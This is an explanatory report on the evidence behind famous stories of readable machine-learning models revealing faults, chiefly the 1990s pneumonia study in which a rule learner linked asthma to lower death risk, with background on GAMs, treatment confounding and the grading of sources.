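# When reading a model's rules led developers to drop it: the pneumonia asthma rule, Amazon's recruiting tool and similar cases

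## Reading a model's learned rules before it is used

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from past examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. People disagree about whether someone needs to be able to read that rule before it is used, and those who think so often cite two stories. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A readable one contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk, so they rejected their most accurate model, a neural network that nobody could read, because they feared what else it might have learned. Some twenty years later, Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants, found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and scrapped it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) tells the hospital story in roughly this form, and *Discrimination,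 artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) says that Amazon stopped because of the bias.

In both stories, someone examines a model and finds a fault, and developers then drop the model. Judging how well the evidence supports these accounts, and how common such cases are, requires some vocabulary, a little arithmetic and a way of grading sources.

### Models a person can read

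Ordish and Hall (2019) explain in *Why explainable machine learning matters for health* that a conventional program applies rules to data to give answers, while machine learning uses data and answers to produce the rules. The data might be ten thousand past patients, each a row of inputs such as age, temperature and medical history, and the answers are their recorded outcomes. Training searches for the settings, called parameters, that bring the model's outputs closest to those outcomes. It keeps any pattern that helps prediction, without checking whether the pattern makes medical sense.

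A transparent model is one whose full workings a person can read directly. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on predicting survival times, has a strict test for this: a collection of simple plots must describe the model completely. A short list of if-then rules is transparent in an obvious way. So is logistic regression, a standard tool of medical statistics, which adds up a score and converts it to a probability:

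score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Each x is an input, which the model multiplies by its coefficient b. The score starts at the baseline b₀. For a yes-or-no input, x is 1 or 0, so the model adds the coefficient for patients who have the condition and nothing for the rest. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of the outcome.

Logistic regression can draw only straight lines. If temperature has a positive coefficient, every extra degree adds the same amount, and a patient who is dangerously cold looks safer than a healthy one. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each coefficient with a curve:

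g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g is the function that turns a probability back into a score, and fⱼ is the curve for input j. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such curves to pneumonia patients' records. Their temperature curve was low between 36 and 40 degrees, somewhat higher for colder patients, and much higher above 40.5.

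Some effects belong to two inputs at once. In the same data cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients, while among patients without cancer the risk rose with age, and no pair of separate curves can express that. A GA2M therefore adds terms for pairs:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The training method first fits the best GAM, then ranks every possible pair of features by how much of the remaining error it would explain, and keeps the top few. The pneumonia model kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs. The explainable boosting machine is a model of this type that picks its pairs automatically. Microsoft researchers released it in the software package described in *InterpretML* (2019).

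Caruana and colleagues thought the pairs were still readable, because a heat map can display each one. But *BAM* (2026), which proposes a simpler form of pair, argues that each pairwise function can have a complicated shape, which makes the model hard to interpret intuitively. The model's size matters at least as much. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. A person could read any part of that model, but the researchers did not try to go through all of it. They looked at three patients and at the six terms that raised each patient's risk most.

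### One coefficient, worked through

About a tenth of the patients in both hospital datasets had the outcome in question, which corresponds to a baseline score of about −2.2, since 1 / (1 + e^2.2) is about 10%. Suppose the model has a yes-or-no input for some earlier illness, with a coefficient of −0.5. An otherwise average patient with the illness scores −2.7, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^2.7), or about 6.3%.

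The coefficient multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, but its effect on the risk depends on where the patient started. For example, a patient at 50% would drop to about 38%. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* explains that this is why medical papers usually report the factor, called the odds ratio, instead of the coefficient. The article, written by infectious-disease specialists, adds that a strange association in a table of odds ratios can alert clinicians to a bias or a data error.

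At this point, a reader can spot a wrong sign without patient records or statistics, just by knowing that doctors regard the illness as dangerous and seeing a minus where a plus should be. The reader can also easily trace the consequences. If a hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the −0.5 would cause an average patient with the illness to be sent home instead of admitted. Deleting the term returns that patient's predicted risk to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 gives 15.4%.

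Curves can also look wrong because of how the data was recorded. The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate showed high risk at very low and very high rates but was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no patient with a recorded rate in that range, apparently because whoever prepared the records had entered 0 for every pulse that seemed normal.

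An odd sign on a learned effect is a reason to investigate, but often the model has accurately reproduced a pattern in the data. The most important cause here is treatment confounding, in which a group looks low-risk in the records because its members received better or earlier care. Correlated inputs can also produce odd signs, and Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining will change the curves of the others. Not everyone who sees an odd sign acts on it. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* notes that the Elixhauser system, which scores patients by their other illnesses, gives negative weights to obesity and AIDS. The paper attributes such negative coefficients to confounding that the inputs do not capture, and its own model, built on Ontario data, showed small negative effects for the same two conditions.

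Whether a rule's sign is wrong also depends on what the model is used for. In the slides for the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

### Opaque models and the alternatives to reading

A model is opaque if a reader cannot tell from its parameters what it has learned. A neural network is the usual example. It passes the inputs through layers of small calculations, each with its own weights. The effect of any one illness is spread over all of them, so a reader cannot find it in a single weight such as −0.5.

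In late 2026, experiments began to show that an AI model can sometimes read networks that are opaque to people. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises experiments by Takehi and colleagues at MIT in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, given only the raw weights, named the game that each of four small networks played. Astra also repaired a network that drove a simulated car by changing 3.5% of its 171,664 weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, then tried this on clinical networks. They simulated patients with brain haemorrhages and trained one network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. With the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra recovered planted relationships reliably in networks of 353 weights but unreliably in networks of 3,457. With a calculator, it found the mistreated group in all six attempts, including three in which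 it did not have the weights and could only query the network's predictions.

That last result counts against the lesson of the two famous stories. If testing finds the fault as reliably as reading does, the fault is not an argument for readable models. But the networks were small and the patients were invented. Liu and Yang also ran a simple search script that found roughly the right group in under a second, though they say they wrote it knowing what sort of group to look for. Someone reading a transparent model may find a fault that nobody thought to test for. How often that happens is an empirical question, and no such machine reader existed at the time of most of the episodes that follow.

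A more common way to deal with an opaque model is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method, applied after training, gives an approximate account of what the model does. One such method computes Shapley values, which measure how much the prediction changes when an input is included rather than left out, averaged over all combinations of the other inputs. Another fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near a single case. Ordish and Hall note that the approximation can be inaccurate, and that even an accurate explanation can be incomplete, as when a heat map marks the part of an X-ray that mattered without showing what the model did with it. A fault found this way is evidence about the model, but it comes from the explanation rather than from reading the model itself.

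Developers mostly rely on testing, and they most often report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the hospital-return data, logistic regression scored 0.752, the GA2M 0.783 and LogitBoost, an opaque method, 0.784. Results like these have weakened the assumption that readable models are less accurate, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines as comparable to the leading opaque methods for data in tables.

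*Practical guide to building machine learning-based clinical prediction models using imbalanced datasets* describes AUC as often misleading when the outcome is rare. A more important weakness here is that AUC cannot reveal treatment confounding. The test patients usually come from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same care, so a model that rates a well-treated group as safe will be right about them, and its AUC will rise.

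An outcome audit is a more targeted test that compares a model's outputs or errors across groups, such as the shares of men and women a hiring tool recommends, without reading the model's workings. The White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* called this a disparity assessment. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An audit can find that women fare worse without identifying the word responsible, and someone who finds that word by reading the model may still not know how much harm it does.

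### Five questions for every episode

A story about a dropped model contains several claims, and some may be much better supported than others. The same five questions apply to each episode.

1. Did the model exist as described? Some anecdotes name no company, no year and no system.
2. Was it transparent? If the model was opaque, nobody can have read the fault off it, though they may have read it off a simpler model trained on the same data.
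3. Did inspection reveal the fault? Inspection means reading the learned rules, weights or curves. A report that a company "realised" its system was biased fits an outcome audit, or a complaint, equally well.
4. Did the fault cause the decision? Projects also end because they work badly, cost too much or lose their sponsor, and a striking fault makes a better story than any of these.
5. Was real deployment at stake? Dropping a research prototype that no hospital or employer was about to use is a smaller event than stopping a system on its way to patients or applicants.

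"They dropped it" can mean that developers halted, edited or replaced a model. Halting means that they stopped using the model, or never started, and put nothing in its place. Editing means that they changed the model, for example by deleting a term, and used the new version. Replacing means that they gave its job to another model. The White House text recommends all three in one passage: compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact, change the inputs, and reconsider using the system if neither is enough. One project can do more than one of these. The distinction matters a lot to the argument about readable models, because the famous stories are about giving up a model, while an edit shows that reading the model helped someone keep it.

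### Grading the sources

The best evidence is a paper, memo or model file from the time of the decision, written before anyone knew how the story would later be used. Next come official inquiries, which take place afterwards but can often demand records and question named people. Third is the recollection of a named participant, who was there and whom others can contradict, but who may remember events as neater than they were. Caruana's account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, which includes the line "One night it learned a surprising rule", dates from about twenty years after the event.

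Unnamed sources rank lower because readers have to trust the journalist's judgement of who they are and what they could have known. The Amazon story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relies on sources to whom Dastin (2018) promised anonymity. Hearsay ranks lowest, and most published versions of both stories are hearsay, even those from respectable publishers.

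Retellings of these cases tend to change details in ways that strengthen the moral. Dastin wrote that Amazon's team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, but the law review article *Automating Discrimination* describes 500 attempts, after which the engineers gave up. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern because the rule-based model had, but Ordish and Hall's summary describes this as something that had been shown.

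Each claim in a story gets its own grade, because an engineer who saw a coefficient first-hand may have heard only office gossip about why the executives cancelled the project.

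## The pneumonia study: what its papers record and what was recalled later

The asthma story comes from a project at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. Unlike most such anecdotes, it has a paper trail, since members of the project published two papers at the time and a third in 2005. The version people usually repeat comes instead from the opening pages of a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, published some twenty years after the events. Caruana had worked on the project as a graduate student, but none of his five co-authors on the 2015 paper appears on the project's own papers.

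### The account of 2015

The researchers hoped that doctors would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. According to Caruana and colleagues, the most accurate models were multitask neural networks, which learn to predict several related outcomes at once. The team also tried a rule learner, a program that produces if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, and it produced the asthma rule on one of the project's datasets. The rule was apparently a result of treatment confounding, since doctors had sent most patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

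One of the project's goals was a clinical trial in which a model's prediction would help doctors decide whom to admit. The neural networks were strong candidates because they were the most accurate models. But if a network had learned the same pattern as the rule learner, it might recommend sending people with asthma home. Caruana and colleagues inferred that "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", but they do not report that anyone looked for the pattern in a network.

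They also make clear that the team made the decision because a network might have other problems that nobody could see, and not because of asthma in itself. The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients. But if pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, had also received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk in the data, a network might recommend keeping them out of hospital, and nobody would know until it happened. The project therefore went forward only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression.

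So someone read the rule learner, but the team dropped the network, in which nobody had observed the fault. Caruana and colleagues say that logistic regression, the model the team kept, had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and that this "could easily be corrected" by changing the coefficient to zero or a positive number. They do not say that anyone made the change.

By Caruana's account, a fault in a readable model made people distrust an unreadable one, but they did not reject a second readable model with the same fault because they knew how to fix it. This differs from the popular lesson that reading a model exposes its faults and leads people to drop it.

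### What the project printed in the 1990s

The project's earliest paper is *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, a 1995 conference paper in which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues explain how the rule learner worked. The team had records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals, and used 9,847 to train the program and the other 4,352 to test it. About 11% of the patients had died. The clinicians on the team chose 47 attributes that a doctor in an emergency department would normally know, including asthma.

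A first program generated a large pool of rules, each of which classified patients with certain findings as low risk or high risk. A second program then chose a subset of the pool. When the chosen rules conflicted for a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and went with the larger sum. A rule about asthma would therefore have counted toward low risk, but other rules could have outweighed it.

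The second program also needed a setting for how much worse it is to call a patient low-risk who then dies than to make the opposite mistake. When Ambrosino and colleagues treated the two mistakes as equally bad, the program called nearly 99% of the test patients low-risk, and 422 of them had died. When they treated the first mistake as 30 times as bad, it called 1,521 patients low-risk, of whom 15 had died, a death rate of about 1%. The clinicians thought a usable model had to reach that level.

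The paper prints two rules as examples. In one, a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level is at low risk. In the other, a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. Neither mentions asthma, but this is very weak evidence against the story, because the authors were explaining a method and say they deliberately did not emphasise the results. If anything, the examples slightly support the story, because the rule Caruana remembers has exactly the form this program produced, with "low risk" as its conclusion.

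Ambrosino and colleagues put a limitation in italics. Their database contained only patients whom doctors had admitted. A model trained on it predicts who will die in hospital, and anyone who uses the model to send people home assumes that patients who do well in hospital would do no worse outside it. The asthma problem is one case of this limitation, since the assumption may fail for patients with asthma. Ambrosino and colleagues do not name any group for whom it may fail, but they planned to check the assumption on a newer dataset that included people treated at home.

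The papers also describe the model the researchers hoped for, which would use only a few findings and be simple enough for a doctor to calculate on paper. A neural network with dozens of inputs would not have met that description, whatever it had learned about asthma.

Two years later the whole group reported its results in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), which compared eight models using the same patients and 46 inputs. The models were the rule learner, logistic regression, a neural network, a decision tree with soft splits, three models based on Bayesian methods or networks of dependencies, and a method that looks up the 400 most similar past patients. Caruana and Ambrosino were among the paper's fifteen authors.

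To match the models' intended use, the researchers had each model select the patients it rated most likely to survive, from the safest 10% up to the safest 60%, and counted how many of them had died. When the models selected about 30% of the patients, all had error rates below 1.5%. At every selection size, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

A one-point difference matters when the rates are only one or two per cent, and the network had some of the best results. Only two of the about 870 patients it picked as the safest fifth of the test group had died. But logistic regression was one of three methods that each ranked first at times, and the researchers could not find a statistically significant difference between it and any of the others. They estimated that detecting one would take a test of between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the pair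 of models. The comparison slightly favoured logistic regression, because its builders had used all the patients, including the later test patients, in a first round of choosing its inputs. Even so, someone reading this paper in 1997 would not have concluded that dropping the network meant giving up much accuracy.

The rule learner's pool contained 738 rules, from which the second program assembled six models with between 90 and 427 rules each. On average these models used 41 of the 46 inputs, so asthma probably appeared in most of them. But Cooper and colleagues print no rule about asthma in their 1997 paper, and they don't mention that it had caused any difficulty. Whoever spotted the asthma rule was going through a list of hundreds of rules, many of which combined several conditions.

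One point in the paper's general description of neural networks fits Caruana's account. The paper calls their black-box nature a weakness, because it is hard to inspect a trained network for what it has learned and hard to add medical knowledge that the training data lack. The 2015 argument relied on the same two difficulties, that the team could not see the other faults and could not have fixed them by hand. But the paper draws no practical conclusion from this weakness. Its discussion treats the network as worth developing further and suggests that another method might choose a smaller set of inputs for it.

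This paper also describes a possible trial similar to the one Caruana remembers. The authors write that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical, but that one could randomly give some clinicians access to a prediction model and see whether they treated more patients at home without worse results. They offer this as "one possibility" and don't give a date or say which model would be used.

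### A larger gap, from a second dataset

Caruana and colleagues say that on one dataset the networks beat logistic regression by a wide margin, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. The 1997 paper contains no corresponding result. The figures evidently come from Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which gives them as 0.863 and 0.774.

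That paper uses data on different patients, from the Pneumonia Patient Outcomes Research Team (PORT), which followed 2,287 people in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax between 1991 and 1994. Some of them had been treated at home, so this was the sort of dataset the two earlier papers had called for. Cooper and colleagues trained 11 models on 1,601 of the patients and tested them on the remaining 686.

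The newer data also used a different outcome. A "dire outcome" meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Of the 79 test patients who had one, 45 did not die. In the older data, only deaths counted, so patients with asthma looked safe because intensive care kept them alive. In the newer data, an asthma patient who went to intensive care with respiratory failure counted as having a dire outcome even if the treatment worked. The misleading pattern would probably be weaker there, and might even be reversed.

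The paper lists the inputs selected for several of the models, and asthma is not among those for the rule learner or logistic regression. The rule learner produced 35 rules using 22 of the 196 available variables, and logistic regression kept 102. Asthma could have entered either model only indirectly, for instance through a count of the patient's other illnesses, if that count included asthma. The network used all the variables, including asthma and a separate variable for any intensive care the patient had needed for asthma in the previous year.

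The margin of 0.86 to 0.77 is also less impressive because logistic regression had done considerably better with fewer training patients. It scored 0.829 with 800 patients and 0.828 with 1,200, but only 0.774 with all 1,601. More data should not normally make a model so much worse, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the way it selected its inputs may have been responsible. With 1,200 training patients, the network led by 0.038, less than half its lead with all 1,601. The rule learner scored 0.851 when trained on the full set, and Cooper and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between that and the network's 0.863.

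| | Hospital records | PORT study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14,199, all admitted to hospital | 2,287, some treated at home |
| Period | 1987–1988 | 1991–1994 |
| Outcome to predict | death in hospital | death, severe complication or certain intensive-care admissions |
| Network's lead over logistic regression (AUC) | about 0.02, as Caruana and colleagues recall it | 0.089, from Cooper and colleagues |
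| Asthma | linked to lower risk in the 2015 model | not among the inputs listed for the rule learner or logistic regression |

No published result shows the asthma pattern and the network's large lead in the same data. The large lead, nine hundredths of AUC, comes from the PORT data, where the listed models did not use asthma and a set of 35 readable rules did about as well as the network. The asthma pattern is documented in the hospital records, where it appeared again in Caruana and colleagues' 2015 model and the readable alternative lost little or no accuracy. Caruana and colleagues say that there were two datasets and that the network's lead on the one other than PORT was only about 0.02. (Their table of results has no neural network in it, so the 0.02 must come from elsewhere.) But they write that the rule turned up on "one of the pneumonia datasets" without specifying which, so a reader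 can easily conclude that the researchers gave up the full nine hundredths to protect people with asthma.

The example of pregnant women may be another sign that the two datasets have been mixed up in memory. Pregnancy is a variable in the PORT study but not among the 46 inputs the team had for the hospital records. This is weak evidence, though, because Caruana and colleagues mention pregnant women only as an example of what might go wrong.

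The 2005 paper is awkward for the story in a more serious way. Its authors include Caruana, along with Cooper, Bruce Buchanan, who worked on the rule learner, and Michael Fine, the project's pneumonia specialist, and they present the network as a promising tool. They work out what might happen if doctors followed it. At the threshold they chose, the network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, whereas doctors had actually sent home 280. Each group contained five people with a dire outcome. The network would therefore have cut admissions by 16.6% of all patients. About 1,256,000 people with pneumonia came to American emergency departments each year, and treating one in hospital cost $7,096 more than treating one at home:

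1,256,000 × 0.166 × $7,096 ≈ $1.479 billion a year

The estimate depends on the assumption that patients whom the network sends home would do as well there as they did under the care they received. Of the 394 patients, 132 had been in hospital, and the authors acknowledge in a footnote that nobody knows how those 132 would have fared at home. They think the assumption is reasonable because the network would send home only people at very low risk, and because it took so many other facts about each patient into account. Neither argument supports the assumption for patients who look low-risk because of their treatment, since the network would place them below the threshold.

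The paper does not warn that a network might send people with asthma home, although this was an obvious place to do so if the team had rejected one for that reason ten years earlier. The obstacle it describes is practical. Hospitals did not yet hold the necessary data in electronic form, and the authors thought that might take another 10 to 15 years. They do call their analysis preliminary and say that any such model would need experimental testing, so they were not proposing immediate use.

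### What doctors received

Caruana and colleagues say that logistic regression "was used instead" of the networks. They most likely mean the Pneumonia Severity Index, which Fine and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. It predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days, using 20 facts that a doctor can collect at the first visit. Cooper and colleagues explain that the index is based on a logistic regression model and that its data came from 78 American hospitals, as did the project's older dataset. In their 2005 comparison, they used logistic regression to try to repeat the index's method on the PORT patients.

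A doctor can calculate the index by hand. The score starts with the patient's age in years, minus ten for women, and the doctor adds points for such things as confusion, rapid breathing and abnormal blood tests. Cancer, liver disease, congestive heart failure, stroke and related conditions, and kidney disease also add points, but asthma does not. A 45-year-old with otherwise normal findings falls in the lowest of the five risk classes whether or not they have asthma, and the suggested treatment is at home.

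The index thus handles asthma as if its coefficient were zero. This matches one of the two corrections that Caruana and colleagues mention, but it could equally have happened without any correction. The logistic regression in the 1997 comparison kept only 20 of the 46 inputs because its builders discarded those that did not make a statistically significant difference, and a similar procedure may have left asthma out of the index. Either way, the index does not treat asthma as a danger, although the doctors in the story believed it was one.

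There is also little sign that the index was adopted because the neural network was rejected. Cooper and colleagues took the logistic regression they tested in 1997 from a study that Fine and a group of clinicians had published in 1995, and used it as the baseline because logistic regression was the standard method in medical research. Fine's group was going to produce a score of this type with or without the machine-learning researchers. They had good reason to want one, since doctors could use it at the bedside without a computer.

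A news item for doctors, *When should you admit*, reported that the index could cut hospital admissions for pneumonia by 31% and shorten the stay of another 19% of patients. It also reported Fine's caution that the index needed more testing in clinics and should not replace a doctor's judgement. In 2000, Marrie and colleagues published a Canadian trial of roughly the kind the project's researchers had imagined. They assigned whole hospitals either to their usual practice or to a standard procedure for pneumonia that included the index, and followed 1,743 patients. The hospitals with the new procedure used fewer resources, and their patients did no worse. The procedure also prescribed a particular antibiotic and gave rules for discharge, so these results cannot be attributed to the index alone.

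A readable model did reach patients through a proper trial, but the papers do not record that it replaced a neural network that someone had been about to use.

### One witness, several tellings

Caruana has told the story many times since 2015, and the later versions add detail. In his AAAS talk of February 2017, he said the team had already trained the network and was considering it for real patients when the rule appeared. They took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought it over and said the pattern was probably real, because they considered asthma a serious risk factor and treated such patients accordingly.

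In the slides for a lecture that August, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) repeats that "we used logistic regression instead" and adds that it was good that they had not deployed the network "back in 1995". That date is two years before the comparison of eight models was published and ten years before the paper with the billion-dollar estimate.

The inference that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern was worded more cautiously over time. In the 2015 paper, they had "certainly" learned it. By February 2017 Caruana was "pretty sure", and in the August slides the wording was "probably". Caruana seems to have been careful about the point that other people most often get wrong. The inference is reasonable, since the network had asthma among its inputs and was flexible enough to use it, and every readable model Caruana reports on had found the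 pattern. Even in 1995, a simple way to test it would have been to change asthma from "no" to "yes" in the test patients' records and see whether the predicted risk went down. None of the accounts mentions anyone trying this.

Caruana also says in the AAAS talk that the team had not known that chest pain and heart disease were associated with lower risk, as they were in the 2015 model, because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. However, the 46 inputs available in 1997 included chest pain, congestive heart failure and ischaemic heart disease, and the largest of that year's rule-based models used 44 of the 46, so it must have used at least one of these three. Caruana may have meant that no rule linked these conditions to low risk, or may have been thinking of a different run of the program. The discrepancy is small and unsurprising after twenty years. Even so, the readable model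 showed the team one misleading pattern and apparently left them unaware of two others in the same data, which counts against the simple moral that readable models reveal such patterns.

The fullest version of the discovery is in Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem*. In it, Richard Ambrosino, the first author of the 1995 paper, noticed the rule while training a rule-based model one night and showed it to Caruana because it made no sense. This fits the documents well, since Ambrosino was developing the program that selected the rules. But Christian attributes the whole scene to Caruana, including the words it gives Ambrosino, so the book does not add a second witness.

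Independent testimony from the others would help greatly. Ambrosino could say whether he saw the rule, and Fine or Cooper could say whether anyone seriously considered giving the network to doctors. The public evidence from them is more limited. In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues thank Fine and Cooper for their help with the pneumonia data and model. This shows that both men were at least in touch with Caruana's group, but not that they confirmed the story about the decision. The title of Ambrosino and Buchanan's 1999 paper, *The use of physician domain knowledge to improve the learning of rule-based models*, indicates that the two builders of the rule learner were by then using doctors' knowledge to improve learned rules. A rule that doctors found absurd would be a good reason to take up that subject, but there are many other possible reasons.

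The story changes when others retell it. In an article for the computer company Dell, Nave quotes the AI researcher Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who calls the story a favourite illustration of the danger of deferring to machines and says that if the researchers had relied on the system, patients with asthma would have been sent home to die. Nave then writes that the risk of acting on the network's recommendations led the researchers to recommend rule-based models instead. In Caruana's account, however, the fault turned up in the rule-based model, and the project went ahead with logistic regression.

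### How far the papers' silence counts

The papers never mention the asthma rule, but this does not refute Caruana's later account. Research groups seldom publish their internal decisions, and a 1990s journal article comparing eight algorithms was not an obvious place for an anecdote about one rule. The 1995 paper shows only two rules out of a pool that probably ran to hundreds, so the omission there is almost no evidence against the account. The omission from the 1997 paper is slightly stronger evidence, because that paper discusses the weaknesses of networks and the asthma rule would have been an ideal example. The omission from the 2005 paper is the hardest to explain, because that paper describes how doctors might use a network and lists what could go wrong. The best explanation in Caruana's favour is that the 2005 paper concerned other patients and a different outcome, for which the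 asthma pattern may not have held.

The papers' omissions do not put the asthma pattern itself in doubt. Caruana and colleagues later used the same hospital records, with the same division into training and test patients, and their readable model again associated asthma with a lower risk of death. A rule learner with asthma among its inputs and hundreds of rules in its pool could easily have found the pattern in those records, and it would be a little surprising if it had not. The account that someone on the team then read the rule and was puzzled by it rests on one named participant's memory, but that memory is plausible and fits the documents. Of the five questions this report asks about each case, the first three therefore have fairly good answers. The models existed, and the papers describe them in detail. The model the team dropped was opaque. Inspection did reveal a fault, though in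 a different model.

It is much less certain that the fault caused the decision. Caruana says that the asthma rule prompted it and that the network's opacity was the reason for it. The 1997 complaint about black boxes shows that such a concern existed within the group at the time. But the papers also give three other reasons why no network reached patients, each of which might have been enough: the clinicians wanted something that fitted on a sheet of paper, the network was not demonstrably better than logistic regression on the hospital records, and hospitals had no convenient way to feed it the data. It is quite possible that the team discussed the asthma rule and agreed that a network was too risky, but would have ended up with the same severity index if the rule had never appeared. Even if Caruana remembers the discussion accurately, his memory can't establish what would have happened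 without the rule.

Caruana says that the team considered using the network on patients. The 1997 paper outlines a clinical trial, but none of the project's papers names a hospital or a date for it, or says that the network would be the model tested. In the terms used here, Caruana describes a replacement. From the papers alone, the network looks more like a research model that was still far from use on patients when a simpler model, which the project's own clinicians were already developing, reached them first.

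## Whether the asthma pattern was an error, and what repairing it does

In 2015, after the project had ended, Caruana and colleagues trained newer models on its hospital records. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, random forests (which average many decision trees) 0.846, the GAM 0.854 and the GA2M 0.858. The GAM and GA2M, which have readable curves, scored slightly higher than the other two. Most of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression seems to come from those curves. The logistic regression used ranges drawn up by doctors, such as ages 40 to 54, and when the researchers gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

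Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that patients with these conditions had also received earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana said in his 2017 AAAS talk that the team had not seen the chest-pain pattern, or a similar one for heart disease, in the rule learner's results. Reading a simple model is therefore an incomplete check on a complex one trained on the same data, because the complex one may have learned patterns that the simple one missed.

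Other curves seem to reflect what doctors did as much as how ill the patients were. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, presumably because doctors did not order the test for people who looked well. The predicted risk also jumped at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues wondered whether doctors treat people over 85 differently.

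### Accurate for an insurer, dangerous for admissions

An example with invented numbers shows how treatment confounding works. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die on an ordinary ward, compared with 10% of other pneumonia patients, and that intensive care cuts any patient's risk of death by three quarters. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous, so they send 90% of the asthma patients to intensive care but only 10% of the others.

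| Invented figures | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Risk on an ordinary ward | 20% | 10% |
| Risk in intensive care | 5% | 2.5% |
| Deaths in intensive care | 45 of 900 | 20 of 800 |
| Deaths on an ordinary ward | 20 of 100 | 720 of 7,200 |
| Death rate in the records | 6.5% | 9.25% |

A logistic regression trained on these records gives asthma a coefficient of about −0.38, the logarithm of the ratio of asthma patients' odds of death to other patients' odds. For ordinary-ward patients only, the coefficient would be +0.81. The training has worked properly. If the records show who had asthma and who died, but not who went to intensive care, −0.38 summarizes them correctly.

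An insurer wants to know how many of next year's patients will die under the care they will actually get. As long as doctors keep sending asthma patients to intensive care, 6.5% of them will die, as the model predicts. Changing the asthma coefficient to +0.81 would raise the prediction to about 19%, nearly three times the actual rate.

A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to each patient at home. Suppose it sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. The others stay, but the asthma patients go home, because their predicted risk reflects the intensive care such patients received. Without that care, 200 of the 1,000 asthma patients die instead of 65, if patients at home fare as they would on an ordinary ward.

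### Whether intensive care explains the pattern

The invented example assumes the explanation it illustrates, and the evidence for that explanation is thin. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that asthma patients usually went straight to intensive care, but they give no figures, and none of their 46 inputs records where in the hospital doctors treated a patient. In the 2017 account, the team's doctors thought that most of these patients had "probably" gone straight into hospital, "or possibly even" into intensive care, and that people with asthma also notice breathing trouble sooner. Later speakers have dropped the hedging. Rudzicz (2026), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, says without qualification that aggressive treatment was what the model had learned.

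The pattern also appears in other patient records. Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014), in *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, compared 2,700 Swiss pneumonia inpatients who had asthma with 2,700 who had no chronic lung disease. Of those with asthma, 1.4% died, against 4.8% of the others. Zein and Erzurum (2017), in *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality*, found that among about 227,000 Americans in hospital with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections, asthma was associated with 59% lower odds of death after adjustment for age, other illnesses and several social factors. But Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 pneumonia patients and found that the 139 with asthma died about as often as the rest.

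Age probably doesn't explain most of the gap, although Terraneo's asthma patients were on average nine years younger than the others. Dusemund and his co-authors matched their two groups on age, sex and month of admission and still found a large gap. The 2015 pneumonia model also had age as an input, so its asthma term should mostly reflect something else.

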